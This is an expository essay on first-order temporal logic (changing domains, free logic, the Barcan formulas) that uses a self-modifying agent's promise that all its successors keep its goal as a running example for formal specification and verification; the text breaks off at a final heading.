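# Quantifying over an agent's successors in temporal logic: changing domains and identity over time

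## The claim to be written down and the notation it needs

Temporal logic is the logic of statements whose truth changes with time, such as "it is raining" or "the server will restart". The philosopher Arthur Prior founded it in its modern form in the 1950s as tense logic. Computer scientists adopted it after a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli, who treated time as the sequence of states a program passes through. They use it to specify what a program must do as it runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* covers both traditions and first-order temporal logic, a richer language for talking about individual things that come into being, change and cease to exist.

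Suppose a program can rewrite its own code, start copies of itself, or build a new program to take over its work. It claims, "Every successor I create will keep my goal." Stating this claim formally requires the richer language. The claim comes from research on self-modifying agents. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that a set of properties "tiles" when an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. The English wording of the claim leaves a good deal open, so we have to specify what it asserts before we can prove or refute it.

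An agent that has not yet created anything has no successors when it makes its promise. If "every" covers only what exists at that moment, the promise covers nobody. Logicians count a statement about all members of an empty class as true, so the agent could make its promise truthfully and then build whatever it liked. To rule out this reading, "every" has to cover things that do not exist yet, and there is more than one way to do that.

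The word "successor" is no clearer. A copy that starts from the agent's saved state, with a few improvements to the code, looks like a successor. A program that the agent writes from scratch, with none of its own memory or code, may or may not be one. Demski and colleagues distinguish an agent-moment, an agent at the time of a single decision, from an agent-over-time, a collection of agent-moments that "we group together into a single identity". That definition contains no rule for the grouping, so anyone who applies it has to supply one.

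Copying raises a further difficulty. Suppose the agent makes two copies and only one keeps the goal. "Every successor" seems to require that both keep it. But the agent could equally have said "I will keep my goal". With two copies that could each be "I", this could mean that at least one keeps the goal or that both do. Gadducci, Laretto and Trotta (2023), in *Specification and verification of a linear-time temporal logic for graph transformation*, use the first reading in a logic for networks whose nodes can split, merge and vanish from one state to the next. In their logic, a node will have a property at the next state if at least one of its continuations has it. By that standard, it would be enough for one copy in a thousand to keep the goal, which is presumably a weaker guarantee than someone worried about the other copies wants.

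### Things, properties and times

A *domain* is the set of things that "every" and "some" range over. A *predicate* stands for a property of those things or a relation between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Temporal Logic* gives the example of a domain of all humans, with properties such as being a woman and relations such as being a parent of someone. For the agent's claim, the main predicate is K, where K(x) means "x keeps the goal". The goal is the one the first agent starts with, so a later agent does not satisfy K merely by adopting new aims and pursuing them faithfully.

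The letter x is a *variable*. Much like a pronoun, it stands for different things in different contexts. A *constant*, such as a, is a name. The *quantifiers* are ∀x, "for every x", and ∃x, "for some x". So ∀xK(x) means that everything is K, and ∃xK(x) means that at least one thing is K.

Formulas are true or false in a *model*, which contains an infinite sequence of times t0, t1, t2, and so on. For each time t, the model specifies a domain D(t) and the things each predicate holds of at that time, so a thing can be K at t0 but not at t5. Some logicians use one domain for all times. *Verifying First-Order Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems via Timers and Rankings* (2026), for instance, evaluates its formulas over an infinite sequence of states with a shared domain. Other logicians let the domain vary as things begin or cease to exist.

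A formula in such a language is true or false only relative to a time. The rules below define when a long formula is true in terms of when the shorter formulas in it are true, where φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

| Formula | True at time t when |
|---|---|
| K(x) | the thing that x stands for is K at t |
| ¬φ ("not φ") | φ is not true at t |
| φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ") | φ and ψ are both true at t |
| φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ") | φ is false at t, or ψ is true at t |
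| ∀xφ | φ is true at t for every thing in D(t) that x could stand for |
| ∃xφ | φ is true at t for at least one thing in D(t) that x could stand for |
| ○φ | φ is true at the next time after t |
| □φ | φ is true at t and at every later time |
| ◇φ | φ is true at t or at some later time |
| □⁻φ | φ is true at t and at every earlier time |
| ◇⁻φ | φ is true at t or at some earlier time |

The operators □ and ◇ include the present. Prior's future operators cover only times strictly after now, but computer scientists usually include the current state, as *Meta-Programming for Linear-time Temporal Answer Set Programming* (2026) does. The choice affects which promises are true. An agent that lacks the goal today and acquires it permanently tomorrow could truthfully say with Prior's operators that it is always going to have the goal, but it could not truthfully say □K(a), which implies K(a).

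The table also stipulates that the variable x keeps referring to the same thing when □ or ○ moves the evaluation from one time to another. This is harmless if x is a stone or a planet, but if x is an agent that copies itself, the stipulation assumes an answer to the question of which later agent, if any, is the same one.

The operators ○ and □ obey an induction principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the axioms for time modelled on the natural numbers:

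φ ∧ □(φ → ○φ) → □φ

If φ is true now, and from now on whenever φ is true it is also true at the next time, then φ is true forever. The informal argument for goal preservation follows this pattern: the first agent has the goal, each generation passes it to the next, so all generations have it. But the principle applies to a single formula, and the informal argument changes its subject at each step, from the first agent to its copy and then to the copy's copy. Applying the principle requires either a φ that covers whichever agents exist at the time or an account of how one agent continues as another.

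### Where the quantifier stands

The order of ∀ and □ makes a difference that English tends to blur. Compare:

- ∀x□K(x): everything that exists now will always be K.
- □∀xK(x): it will always be that everything is K.

To check ∀x□K(x) at t0, one takes each thing in D(t0) and follows it through all later times. To check □∀xK(x), one goes to each later time and checks everything in the domain at that time. Suppose every house now on a street has a slate roof and will always keep it, but next year somebody builds a house there with a tin roof. If K means "has a slate roof", the first formula is true today and the second is false, because the tin-roofed house is in next year's domain but not in today's.

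Philosophers also draw this distinction for claims about possibility. Gabriel Uzquiano's lecture notes *Quantified Modal Logic* use the sentence "Someone rich could have been poor". It can mean that some actual rich person might have been poor, which is true of most rich people. It can also mean that there might have been somebody both rich and poor, which is absurd. The first reading is called *de re*, "about the thing", and the second *de dicto*, "about what is said".

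The sentence "A philosopher will be a king" has four readings in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It can mean that someone who is a philosopher now will become king, that someone alive now will later be philosopher and king at once, that there will be someone who is a philosopher then and a king later still, or that there will be someone who is both at the same time. Goranko and Rumberg (2024), in *Notes to Temporal Logic*, acknowledge that the example comes from Antony Galton's earlier version of the entry. In the last two readings, the future king need not have been born yet. A claim about successors that do not exist yet needs a reading of this kind, with the quantifier inside the scope of the temporal operator, unless the domain contains future agents from the start.

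### A history with one fork and one merge

Everything so far can be tried out on a history of seven agents at most, and in fact six are enough.

| Time | Agents that exist | How they came about | K holds of | K fails for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | a | a is the first agent | a | – |
| t1 | b, h | b runs from a's updated state; a built h from scratch as a separate agent | b | h |
| t2 | c, d, h | b has forked into c and d; h remains | c | d, h |
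| t3 and ever after | e, h | c and d have merged into e; h remains | e | h |

By stipulation, h is the same agent from t1 onwards, and e is the same agent from t3 onwards. Although b has a new letter, it may be either a new agent or a under another label, since the history is compatible with both. Labels alone do not determine identity. Gadducci and colleagues describe a system that moves back and forth between two states, with an item i that appears in only one of them. Each time i reappears, the system may have recreated the old item or reused its identifier for a new one.

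The first agent made h, but h has inherited nothing from it, so whether h breaks the promise depends on what "successor" means. The fork at t2 leaves one branch with the goal and one without. The merge produces e, which is K although one of the two agents that went into it was not. The goal is present at every step in the history through c, but it disappears at t2 and returns at t3 in the history through d.

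Some formulas already have clear truth values. At t0, ∀xK(x) is true, because a is the only thing in the domain and a is K. From t1 onwards it is false, because h stays in the domain and never acquires the goal. So □∀xK(x) is false at t0. The weaker □∃xK(x), "there will always be something that is K", is true at t0, because something is K at every time: a at t0, then b, then c, and e from t3 onwards.

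Neither formula expresses the agent's promise. The first would be false even if h were a stranger's work, because it requires everything that exists to have the goal. The second would be true even if the only K agents had no connection with a. Both can be evaluated by checking each time separately, without tracking which agent continues which. This makes them easy to evaluate, but it is also why they fail to express the promise.

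Evaluating ∀x□K(x) at t0 requires following a, the only agent that exists then, but no agent at t1 is labelled a. If b is a, then K holds of it at t1, but at the fork that follows, a might be c, d, both or neither. If b is not a, then a has ceased to exist, and the semantics must specify whether an agent that no longer exists still keeps its goal.

Even the simple statement "c is a successor of a" needs care to formalize, because no domain in the history contains both agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same problem using the example of a speaker who claims to have a friend descended from one of William the Conqueror's followers. In the encyclopedia's models, a relation can hold at a time between things that do not exist at that time, as long as each exists at some time. The models therefore allow a successor relation but do not specify which pairs of agents belong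 to it.

The order of these decisions follows from their dependencies. The range of the quantifiers comes first, because a formula with ∀ has no definite meaning without one, and because the range determines when a ∀x□ formula implies its □∀x counterpart. Next comes the phrase "my successor", which seems to pick out a single agent at t1 (setting h aside) but fails to do so at t2. That failure raises the question of whether a is identical with any of the later agents and, if identity cannot handle forks and merges, what relation could replace it. The question of whether one branch or all of them must be K makes sense only once we have such a relation. What the relation consists in for agents, whether shared code, shared memory or something else, can wait until then, because the logical rules are the same for any choice of relation.

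## Choosing what the quantifiers range over

The meaning of "every" in a formula depends on what the model puts into the domain D(t). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the sentence "Every human is born after 1888", which is true if "every human" covers only the people now alive and false if it covers everyone who has ever lived. A promise about successors raises the same issue, but the doubtful cases lie in the future.

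### Four kinds of domain

Let U be the set of everything that exists at some time. The encyclopedia distinguishes four arrangements by comparing D(t) with D(u) for any time t earlier than u. Each arrangement gives the clause for ∀ a different natural reading.

- Varying domains: there is no condition on D(t) and D(u). ∀xφ is true at t when φ is true at t of everything that exists at t.
- Growing domains: every member of D(t) is also in D(u). ∀xφ is true at t when φ is true at t of everything that exists at t or existed before.
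- Shrinking domains: every member of D(u) is also in D(t). ∀xφ is true at t when φ is true at t of everything that exists at t or will exist later.
- Constant domain: D(t) is U at every time. ∀xφ is true at t when φ is true at t of everything that ever exists.

The next table applies these to the history with one fork and one merge. For now, I assume that each letter stands for a different agent, so b is not just a new label for a.

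| Domain | t0 | t1 | t2 | t3 and ever after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying | a | b, h | c, d, h | e, h |
| Growing | a | a, b, h | a, b, c, d, h | a, b, c, d, e, h |
| Shrinking | a, b, c, d, e, h | b, c, d, e, h | c, d, e, h | e, h |
| Constant | a, b, c, d, e, h | a, b, c, d, e, h | a, b, c, d, e, h | a, b, c, d, e, h |

With varying or growing domains, ∀xK(x) is true at t0. But with growing domains, we also have to check whether K holds of a at t1, when a no longer exists. With shrinking or constant domains, we have to check whether K holds of h at t0, before a has built it. So with every choice except varying domains, we have to ask whether K can hold of an agent at a time when that agent does not exist.

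### What varying domains cost

Varying domains avoid that question for quantifiers, but it arises again for names. In classical logic, if everything is φ, then n is φ, whatever n names. This rule, universal instantiation, is written ∀xφ(x) → φ(n), and it fails with varying domains. At t0 everything is K, but it does not follow that h is K, because h already names something in U that is outside D(t0). For the same reason, ∃x(x = h), "there is such a thing as h", is false at t0, although every formula of this form is valid in classical logic.

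The axioms have to change accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic System FOTL(CD) for the Minimal FOTL with Constant Domain Semantics* keeps the classical rule for any term. Goranko and Rumberg (2024), in *Axiomatic System FOTL(VD) for the Minimal FOTL with Varying Domain Semantics*, replace it with

∀y(∀xφ(x) → φ(y))

The extra quantifier at the front does the restricting. Because y itself ranges over D(t), the formula allows a step from "everything" to a particular thing only if that thing exists at t. To take the step for a name, one first has to show that its bearer exists:

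(∀xφ(x) ∧ E(n)) → φ(n)

With varying domains E needs no definition of its own, since E(n) amounts to ∃x(x = n).

Suppose an engineer has proved □∀xK(x) for a system and wants to conclude □K(c) for one agent in it. The restricted rule gives her only □(E(c) → K(c)), which means that c is K at every time when c exists. To remove the condition, she would have to prove that c exists forever, which is false in most systems. The restriction therefore makes her proof longer, but it also prevents her from drawing an unjustified conclusion. Restricting the rule also makes some theorems unprovable. For instance, the usual proof of the converse Barcan formula starts with an unrestricted instantiation.

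In the system for varying domains, Goranko and Rumberg include the axiom ∀xφ ↔ φ for any φ that does not contain x as a free variable. This axiom assumes that the domain is never empty. If φ is "something exists", the axiom fails at a time when no agent exists, because "for every x, something exists" is then true for lack of a counterexample, while "something exists" is false. The assumption holds in the example, where h runs forever, but an agent could shut itself down and leave no agents behind. A model that has to cover that case needs a logic that permits empty domains, which logicians call an inclusive logic.

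### Whether K(a) can be true after a is gone

The restricted rule comes from free logic, a family of logics in which a name may lack an existing bearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Logic* (2010) traces the term to the logician Karel Lambert, who shortened it from "logic free of existence assumptions". The simplest models of free logic have an inner domain of existing things and an outer domain of the rest. Quantifiers range over the inner domain only, while a name may refer to a member of either. A temporal model with varying domains has this structure at each moment, with D(t) as the inner domain and the rest of U as the outer one.

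Free logicians disagree about the truth value of simple sentences containing a name with no existing bearer. Aristotle held that if Socrates does not exist, "Socrates is well" and "Socrates is sick" are both false. Negative free logic generalizes this and makes every such sentence false. Positive free logic allows some of them to be true, at least identities such as a = a. Neutral free logic gives them a third value, so it also needs rules for how "not" and "and" treat that value.

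In the history, a is K at t0 and is gone by t1. On the negative policy K(a) is false from t1 onwards, so □K(a) is false at t0. That seems too strict, since a kept its goal for as long as it ran. Worse, ¬K(a) becomes true, so a monitor that raises an alarm whenever some agent is not K would go off each time an agent shut down. The outcome also depends on which predicate is basic. If it were L, "has lost the goal", with K defined as ¬L, then L(a) would be false after a had gone and K(a) would be true.

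Under the positive policy, K(a) may hold forever in the model, which makes □K(a) true even if no agent with the goal is still running. The encyclopedia gives a model in which P(a) is true and ∃xP(x) is false, because a belongs to the outer domain and the inner domain is empty. The negative policy rules this out because under it K(a) implies E(a), and therefore ∃xK(x). Kubiszeski, in *Existence and Predication in Free Logics*, argues that this link between having a property and existing explains why negative free logics prove more than positive ones.

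For K itself, we can avoid the dispute by writing □(E(a) → K(a)), which means that a keeps the goal for as long as it exists. Both policies make this true at t0, because K(a) matters only at times when a exists. One weakness is that an agent can satisfy the formula by deleting itself.

The dispute is harder to avoid for relations. Write S(x, y) for "x is a successor of y". Since a and c never exist together, a strictly negative policy makes S(c, a) false at every time, and does the same for every other agent that comes after a. The promise that every successor of a is K would then be vacuously true from t1 onwards, whatever a had built, because a would have no successors. A logic for successors therefore has to treat at least S positively. It can still treat K negatively by adding an axiom that only existing agents are K.

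### Simulating varying domains with an existence predicate

There is a way to have both the classical rule and quantifiers that cover only what exists. Keep a constant domain, add E as a basic predicate, and rewrite every quantifier:

- ∀xφ becomes ∀x(E(x) → φ)
- ∃xφ becomes ∃x(E(x) ∧ φ)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a formula is valid with varying domains exactly when its rewritten version is valid with a constant domain. So anything one could prove about varying domains can still be proved in rewritten form. The rewriting also preserves the restriction on universal instantiation. From ∀x(E(x) → K(x)), the classical rule yields E(h) → K(h), and one must still show that h exists to conclude K(h).

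The position of the condition E(x) affects which agents a formula covers. The translation of ∀x□K(x) is ∀x(E(x) → □K(x)), which at t0 concerns only a. Moving the condition inside the box gives ∀x□(E(x) → K(x)), which concerns all six agents and requires each to be K whenever it exists. This second formula is false at t0, and either h or d is enough to make it false. Both formulas are easy to misread as "every agent keeps the goal".

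Replacing E(x) with ◇⁻E(x), "x exists now or did earlier", makes the quantifier behave as it would with growing domains. Replacing it with ◇E(x), "x exists now or will later", makes it behave as it would with shrinking domains. A constant domain with an existence predicate can therefore simulate the other three kinds of domain, and different formulas in one specification can use different ranges.

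The two approaches still differ in what they can express directly. Suppose a must approve the design of each agent in advance, and let A(x) mean "a has approved x's design". With a constant domain, "a has already approved every agent that will ever exist" is ∀x(◇E(x) → A(x)). With varying domains, the quantifier reaches a future agent only after □ has moved the evaluation to that agent's time, and the formula can then no longer refer specifically to the present. The nearest substitute is □∀x◇⁻A(x), which is also true if a approves each agent at the moment of its creation. For a safety requirement, it matters whether approval comes before anything is built or only as each agent is created. Expressing the original claim with varying domains requires an extra operator that marks a time so that the formula can return to it.

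Agents that never come to exist cause a further problem. Suppose a draws up a plan for an agent g and then abandons it. Since U contains only things that exist at some time, the name g refers to nothing on either approach. Goranko and Rumberg mention two repairs. One is to add isolated moments or possible worlds in which such things exist. The other is to allow U to contain things that are in no D(t), which seems simpler for abandoned designs, since g goes into U and E(g) is false at every time. The promise ∀x□(E(x) → K(x)) then places no requirement on g, as it should. But an unrestricted ∀x now covers abandoned designs as well as future agents, so "every x" no longer means "everything that ever exists".

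The translation is also open to the philosophical objection that existence may not be a property, and that a constant domain seems to treat future agents as if they already existed. Someone writing a specification can read E as a status flag and leave that dispute open.

Over the natural numbers, first-order temporal logic with a constant domain has no complete list of axioms and rules that a machine could apply, even if formulas are limited to two variables and one-place predicates. The encyclopedia lists a few fragments that do have one. In the monodic fragment, for example, at most one free variable may occur within the scope of a temporal operator. The formula □(E(x) → K(x)) meets that condition, but □(S(x, y) → K(x)) does not, because it has two free variables. The monodic fragment no longer has a complete list once the identity sign is added, which is a reason to take E as a basic predicate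 instead of defining it as ∃y(y = x).

### Creating objects in a constant domain

*A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems* (Platzer, 2012) uses a constant domain in this way. Platzer wanted to prove that cars on a road never collide, even though new cars keep joining it. His logic models the traffic as a program α that combines control decisions with differential equations for the cars' motion. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true in every state that α can reach. If α is a loop that can stop after any number of rounds, [α]φ means much the same as □φ.

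Every state has the same infinite set of objects of each sort, such as the sort C of cars. A function E has the value 1 for the objects that exist in a state and 0 for those that do not exist yet or any longer. In each state only finitely many objects have the value 1. Platzer then defines the creation of a new car, n := new C, as a short program:

(∀j:C n := j); ?(E(n) = 0); E(n) := 1

The first instruction lets n be any object of sort C. The second is a test that discards every run in which that object already exists. The third sets the object's flag to 1. To remove a car, the program sets its flag back to 0. The domain never changes, and a program can give an object a position and a speed before setting its flag to 1.

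Platzer chose this design partly to avoid the subtleties of free logic. Every name refers to something in the domain, so the standard rules apply. In effect this is a positive policy, because a car that does not exist still has a position, although its value doesn't matter. To quantify over existing cars only, he writes ∀i:C! φ as an abbreviation for ∀i:C (E(i) = 1 → φ), the same translation with E as before.

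The treatment of creation in proofs carries over directly to agents. To prove that φ holds of every existing object after the creation of n, it is enough to prove two things:

- φ holds of n after its creation;
- φ still holds of each object that existed before, once n is there.

With K as φ, the first condition is that the new agent has the goal, and the second is that creating it has not made any older agent lose the goal. Induction over the rounds of the loop then covers any number of new agents. In the history, this method of proving □∀x(E(x) → K(x)) fails at the creation of h, because h does not meet the first condition.

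Platzer's cars meet the first condition because of a test in the program. A new car may join only if, for each existing car, whichever of the two is ahead is at least as fast as the other and accelerating at least as much. He found that some such condition is necessary, since cars with badly matched speeds can crash even if all of them brake. He proved that with this test no collision occurs, however many cars appear. A program could similarly test each new agent for K. But this logic discards any run in which a test fails, so the theorem covers only systems in which no unsuitable car ever joins. For a self-modifying agent, building a test that reliably detects K may well take most of the effort.

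The statement n := new C can pick an object that the program removed earlier, because E(n) = 0 is true both of objects that have never existed and of objects that no longer exist. The "new" agent at t2 could therefore be a, switched on again. This is harmless for cars, since collisions do not depend on whether two cars on the road at different times are the same object, but it is awkward for agents. Whether two agents are the same object affects which agents are successors of which, and whether an old approval applies to a new agent. A second flag that records whether an object has ever existed would solve this, if the program tested it at creation and never reset it.

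Platzer also proves that no effective set of rules can derive every valid formula of his logic. Creating and linking objects is enough for this result, because one can represent a number by a chain of linked objects and add two numbers by creating a new link for each link in their chains. The logic can then express arithmetic, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies. The completeness result in his title is therefore relative to a smaller logic, in which programs consist only of differential equations quantified over objects. His rules derive every valid formula of the full logic if one may assume all valid formulas of the smaller one, so object creation adds no incompleteness beyond that of the smaller logic. But no effective set of rules can derive all valid formulas of the smaller logic either, so the result doesn't provide a method for deciding every question about a system.

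The proof relies on there being only finitely many existing objects. A run of the program changes the initial state in only finitely many places, so Platzer can encode each reachable state as a single real number. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer 2012) reports that the wider family of logics that includes this one has theorem provers and applications to cars, aircraft and railways.

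### Which domain to use for successors that nobody has designed

A constant domain can cover successors that have not been designed yet, because it does not require a list of them. In Platzer's car example, the domain is an infinite supply of objects, and the model need not specify anything about an unused object except that its flag is 0. A statement about one particular unused object, such as "this one will be K", therefore has no basis until somebody designs the agent, and only general statements about whatever comes to exist are worth proving.

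With varying domains, a's promise is □∀x(S(x, a) → K(x)), and with a constant domain it is ∀x□((E(x) ∧ S(x, a)) → K(x)). The formulas are true in the same histories, so either approach works for this promise.

The main argument for varying domains is that they are harder to misuse. With a constant domain, someone will eventually forget to write E(x), and under the positive policy ∃xK(x) can then be true because of an agent that exists only as a plan. If all the requirements concern agents at times when they exist, varying domains are enough, and I expect them to produce fewer errors.

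A constant domain with an existence predicate is the better choice when a requirement connects the present with agents that do not exist yet, as advance approval does, or mentions designs that may never be built. Each quantifier then needs E(x) attached unless the requirement is meant to include things that do not exist. Growing domains suit an audit in which deleted agents remain accountable, though the condition ◇⁻E(x) has the same effect in a constant domain.

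## Testing whether the Barcan formulas hold

Suppose every agent now running will keep the goal for as long as it runs. Whether every agent running next year will then have the goal depends on the domains. The general form of this inference is the *Barcan formula*:

∀x□φ(x) → □∀xφ(x)

According to the temporal Barcan formula, if everything will always be φ, then it will always be the case that everything is φ. The formula is named after the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus. Simchen (2013) traces it to an axiom in a 1946 paper that she published as Ruth Barcan. That paper was about necessity and possibility, and Arthur Prior examined the temporal version in his 1957 book *Time and Modality*.

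Swapping the two sides gives the converse formula, and putting □⁻ for □ gives a past version of each.

| Name | Formula | Condition on the domains |
|---|---|---|
| Future Barcan formula | ∀x□φ(x) → □∀xφ(x) | they never grow |
| Converse future formula | □∀xφ(x) → ∀x□φ(x) | they never shrink |
| Past Barcan formula | ∀x□⁻φ(x) → □⁻∀xφ(x) | they never shrink |
| Converse past formula | □⁻∀xφ(x) → ∀x□⁻φ(x) | they never grow |

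The conditions are swapped in the past versions because a thing that vanishes going forwards in time appears going backwards. A constant domain neither grows nor shrinks, so all four formulas hold in it.

The future Barcan formula also has an equivalent version with "some", ◇∃xφ(x) → ∃x◇φ(x), which means that if there will be something that is φ, then there is already something that will be φ. This version is easier to doubt, because a server may well have a rogue agent on it next year even if no agent on it today is going to turn rogue.

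### Why the Barcan formula needs domains that never grow

Suppose the domains never grow and ∀x□φ(x) is true at t. Let u be any time from t onwards and d any thing in D(u). Since the domains never grow, d is in D(t), so □φ(x) is true of d at t. Therefore φ is true of d at u. This holds for any u and d, so □∀xφ(x) is true at t. *Quantified Modal Logic* proves this half for possible worlds.

Suppose the domain does grow, so that some d is in D(u) but not in an earlier D(t). Let P be a predicate that holds, at every time, of exactly the members of D(t). Then ∀x□P(x) is true at t, but □∀xP(x) is false, because d is in D(u) and P does not hold of d. So whenever anything new appears, the formula fails for at least one choice of φ.

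The Barcan formula need not fail for every choice of K. If all the newcomers are K, someone who relies on the formula will reach a true conclusion by luck. Testing a proof method on systems where nothing goes wrong will therefore not reveal that the method depends on the formula.

The proof of the converse has the same structure. If the domains never shrink, anything in D(t) is still in D(u), so whatever is true of everything at u is true of it. If something disappears, the formula fails for the predicate E.

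### Counterexamples in the history with one fork and one merge

We use the history with varying domains and still assume that each letter names a different agent. For the Barcan formula, we let φ(x) be E(x) → K(x), which means "x is K if it exists".

- ∀x□(E(x) → K(x)) is true at t0. Only a is in range, a is K at t0, and from t1 onwards a does not exist.
- □∀x(E(x) → K(x)) is false at t0, because h exists at t1 and is not K.

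For the converse, let φ(x) be E(x).

- □∀xE(x) is true at t0, because at each time everything that exists then exists.
- ∀x□E(x) is false at t0, because a is gone at t1.

In a constant domain, both premises are false. The first now covers all six agents, and h still makes it false. The second is false because b is in the domain at t0 but does not exist yet. Both conditionals are therefore true, but a constant domain makes the premise of the Barcan formula much harder to establish, because examining the agents running at t0 is not enough.

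A guarantee about every existing agent does not extend to agents created later. If an auditor examines every agent on a system at t0 and proves that each will keep the goal until it shuts down, she has proved ∀x□(E(x) → K(x)) with varying domains. The system's operator might conclude from her proof that agents on this system keep the goal, which is □∀x(E(x) → K(x)). The auditor made no mistake, but the operator's conclusion is false because h exists at t1 without the goal. To establish his conclusion, she would also have to prove that every new agent has the goal when it starts, as in Platzer's rule for new objects, and keeps it while it runs.

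The converse formula causes fewer problems here because, with E(x) → K(x) as φ(x), it holds however the domains change. If at every time all existing agents are K, then each present agent is K whenever it exists, and E(x) → K(x) is trivially true of it at all other times. The converse becomes risky only if one drops the condition E(x) and uses K(x) alone as φ(x).

### How the Barcan formula gets into a proof unnoticed

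The Barcan formula may already be a theorem of a logic for agents that multiply, though few people would add it deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives it from the classical quantifier rules and ordinary principles about past and future. The derivation below is a little shorter because it follows the one for possibility in *Quantified Modal Logic* and its operators include the present.

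1. ∀x□φ(x) → □φ(x). This is universal instantiation: what is true of everything is true of x.
2. ◇⁻∀x□φ(x) → ◇⁻□φ(x). Line 1 is a theorem, so it held at every earlier time too. If its left side was true at one of those times, so was its right side.
3. ◇⁻□φ(x) → φ(x). If φ was going to hold from some earlier time onwards, it holds now.
4. ◇⁻∀x□φ(x) → φ(x). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. ◇⁻∀x□φ(x) → ∀xφ(x). The left side of line 4 says nothing about any particular x, so the right side holds for every x.
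6. □◇⁻∀x□φ(x) → □∀xφ(x). Line 5 is a theorem, so it also holds at all later times.
7. ∀x□φ(x) → □◇⁻∀x□φ(x). If something is true now, then at every later time it will have been true at some point.
8. ∀x□φ(x) → □∀xφ(x). This follows from lines 7 and 6.

The conclusion is false in the history with varying domains, and the mistake is in line 2. If φ(x) is again E(x) → K(x), the left side of line 5 is true at t1 because the auditor's statement was true at t0, but the right side is false because h exists and is not K. At t1, x can stand for h, so line 2 applies a statement about everything in the quantifier's range at t0 to h, which was not in that range.

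The restricted rule for varying domains, ∀y(∀x□φ(x) → □φ(y)), blocks this step. The rule holds at every earlier time, but at each of those times it covers only what existed then. Applying it to h would require moving the quantifier over y outside the past operator, from □⁻∀y to ∀y□⁻. That move is the converse Barcan formula for the past, which, like the future Barcan formula, requires that domains never grow.

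Saul Kripke found the same kind of fault in the standard proof of the converse future formula, as *Quantified Modal Logic* recounts. That proof starts from ∀xφ(x) → φ(y) and puts □ in front. Kripke argued that a theorem with a free variable y is shorthand for a statement about every y. Putting □ in front of the full statement gives □∀y, but the proof needs ∀y□, and only the converse formula would justify moving from □∀y to ∀y□.

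The derivation of the Barcan formula also depends on having a past operator. Classical quantifier rules combined with future operators alone yield the converse formula but not the Barcan formula. They are sound for growing domains, where nothing drops out of the domain over time. Cresswell (1991), in *In Defence of the Barcan Formula*, calls this condition the inclusion requirement and observes that it forces all domains to be equal if one can also move between worlds in the opposite direction, which a past operator makes possible for times. A developer might have a working future-only logic for growing domains and add ◇⁻ to write "has been approved". If she extends the classical rules to the new operator, she gets the Barcan formula as well, and her logic is no longer sound for systems that create agents.

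The classical rules also have the surprising consequence that nothing ever ceases to exist, if ∃y(y = x) means "x exists". The theorem ∀x∃y(y = x), that everything is identical with something, always holds, so by the converse formula each present thing will always be identical with something. With a constant domain and a separate predicate E, this means only that a stays in the domain after it stops running, which is harmless. Some philosophers nevertheless accept that nothing ever ceases to exist.

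### Prior's objection and the wider quantifier

According to Cresswell, Prior read the operator as "it is and always will be that", the sense □ has in the audit example. He thought the Barcan formula false because something new might lack a property that everything now existing will always have. *Prior and the Barcan Formula* (Lichtblau 1976) gives an instance that also covers the past: if someone is flying, has flown or will fly to Mars, then someone who exists now is flying, has flown or will fly there. This could be false, because the first person to make the trip may not have been born yet.

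The philosopher Gerald Massey answered that the formula sounds false only if "there is" means "there is now". He argued that it is a truism when read timelessly, since if at some time something flies to Mars, then something flies to Mars at some time. Lichtblau replies that Prior never doubted the timeless version, and was objecting to the formula in a logic whose quantifiers cover only what exists at the time in question.

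Tobias Chapman objected that the formula is true even if "there is" always means "there is now", because if something existing now flies to Mars at some time, then there is now something that flies there at some time. But this replaces Prior's premise, ◇∃xφ(x), with ∃x◇φ(x). As Lichtblau explains, Prior's operator moves the evaluation to another time, so a quantifier inside it covers what exists then.

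Zhou Jun (2020), in *巴坎公式与时态逻辑* ("The Barcan Formula and Temporal Logic"), sides with Prior. Zhou argues that tense logic should reject the Barcan formula because the formula and its converse together require the same domain at every time, whereas in the real world different things exist at different times. This shows only that at least one of the two formulas must be rejected. In a world where things vanished but nothing new appeared, the Barcan formula would hold and its converse would fail. Rejecting the Barcan formula itself requires the further premise that things come into existence, which is hardly controversial for people and is stipulated for the agents in the history.

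In 1962 Marcus defended her formula by objecting to reading ∃xφ(x) as "there is an x such that φ(x)", because those words imply existence. One alternative is the *substitutional* reading, on which ∃xφ(x) is true if φ(n) is true for some name n. Cresswell thinks her article leaves open whether she meant this or a quantifier over a wider domain. For agents, the substitutional reading requires a name for every agent that anyone will ever build. A numbering scheme could supply these names. A fixed stock of names then behaves like a constant domain, and the Barcan formula holds. If new names enter the language as agents appear, the formula can fail again.

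Cresswell himself proposes to collect the domains of all times into one and let ∀ range over that, which makes the Barcan formula true. He argues that this wide quantifier is the better starting point because E can narrow it to Prior's, while there is no simple way to express the wide one using Prior's, the same limitation that made advance approval hard to state. He adds that anyone whose models contain a domain for each time has already accepted the things in those domains, and refusing to quantify over them all at once does not undo that.

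Prior could answer that he never accepted such models. Copeland (2016), in *Prior, translational semantics, and the barcan formula*, revives the "translational" semantics that Prior used before the revolution in semantics of the late 1960s and 1970s, extends it to quantifiers, and formalizes Prior's counterexample in it. So the counterexample still holds without the models that Cresswell's argument relies on. However, anyone who specifies software with sets of states and agents has already accepted those models.

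Cresswell shows that we can't avoid the problem by giving K(x) no truth value when x does not exist. If one missing value makes the whole formula undefined, ∀x□K(x) has no truth value at t0, because a is missing at t1. The same happens at any time when some existing agent will later shut down. Ignoring the undefined cases instead gives worse results. If an agent lacks the goal today and will be gone tomorrow, K(x) ∧ □K(x) is undefined for it, so we skip that agent. If all the other agents satisfy the formula, "every agent has the goal and always will" counts as true, although the skipped agent lacks the goal now.

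### Agents that exist before anyone builds them

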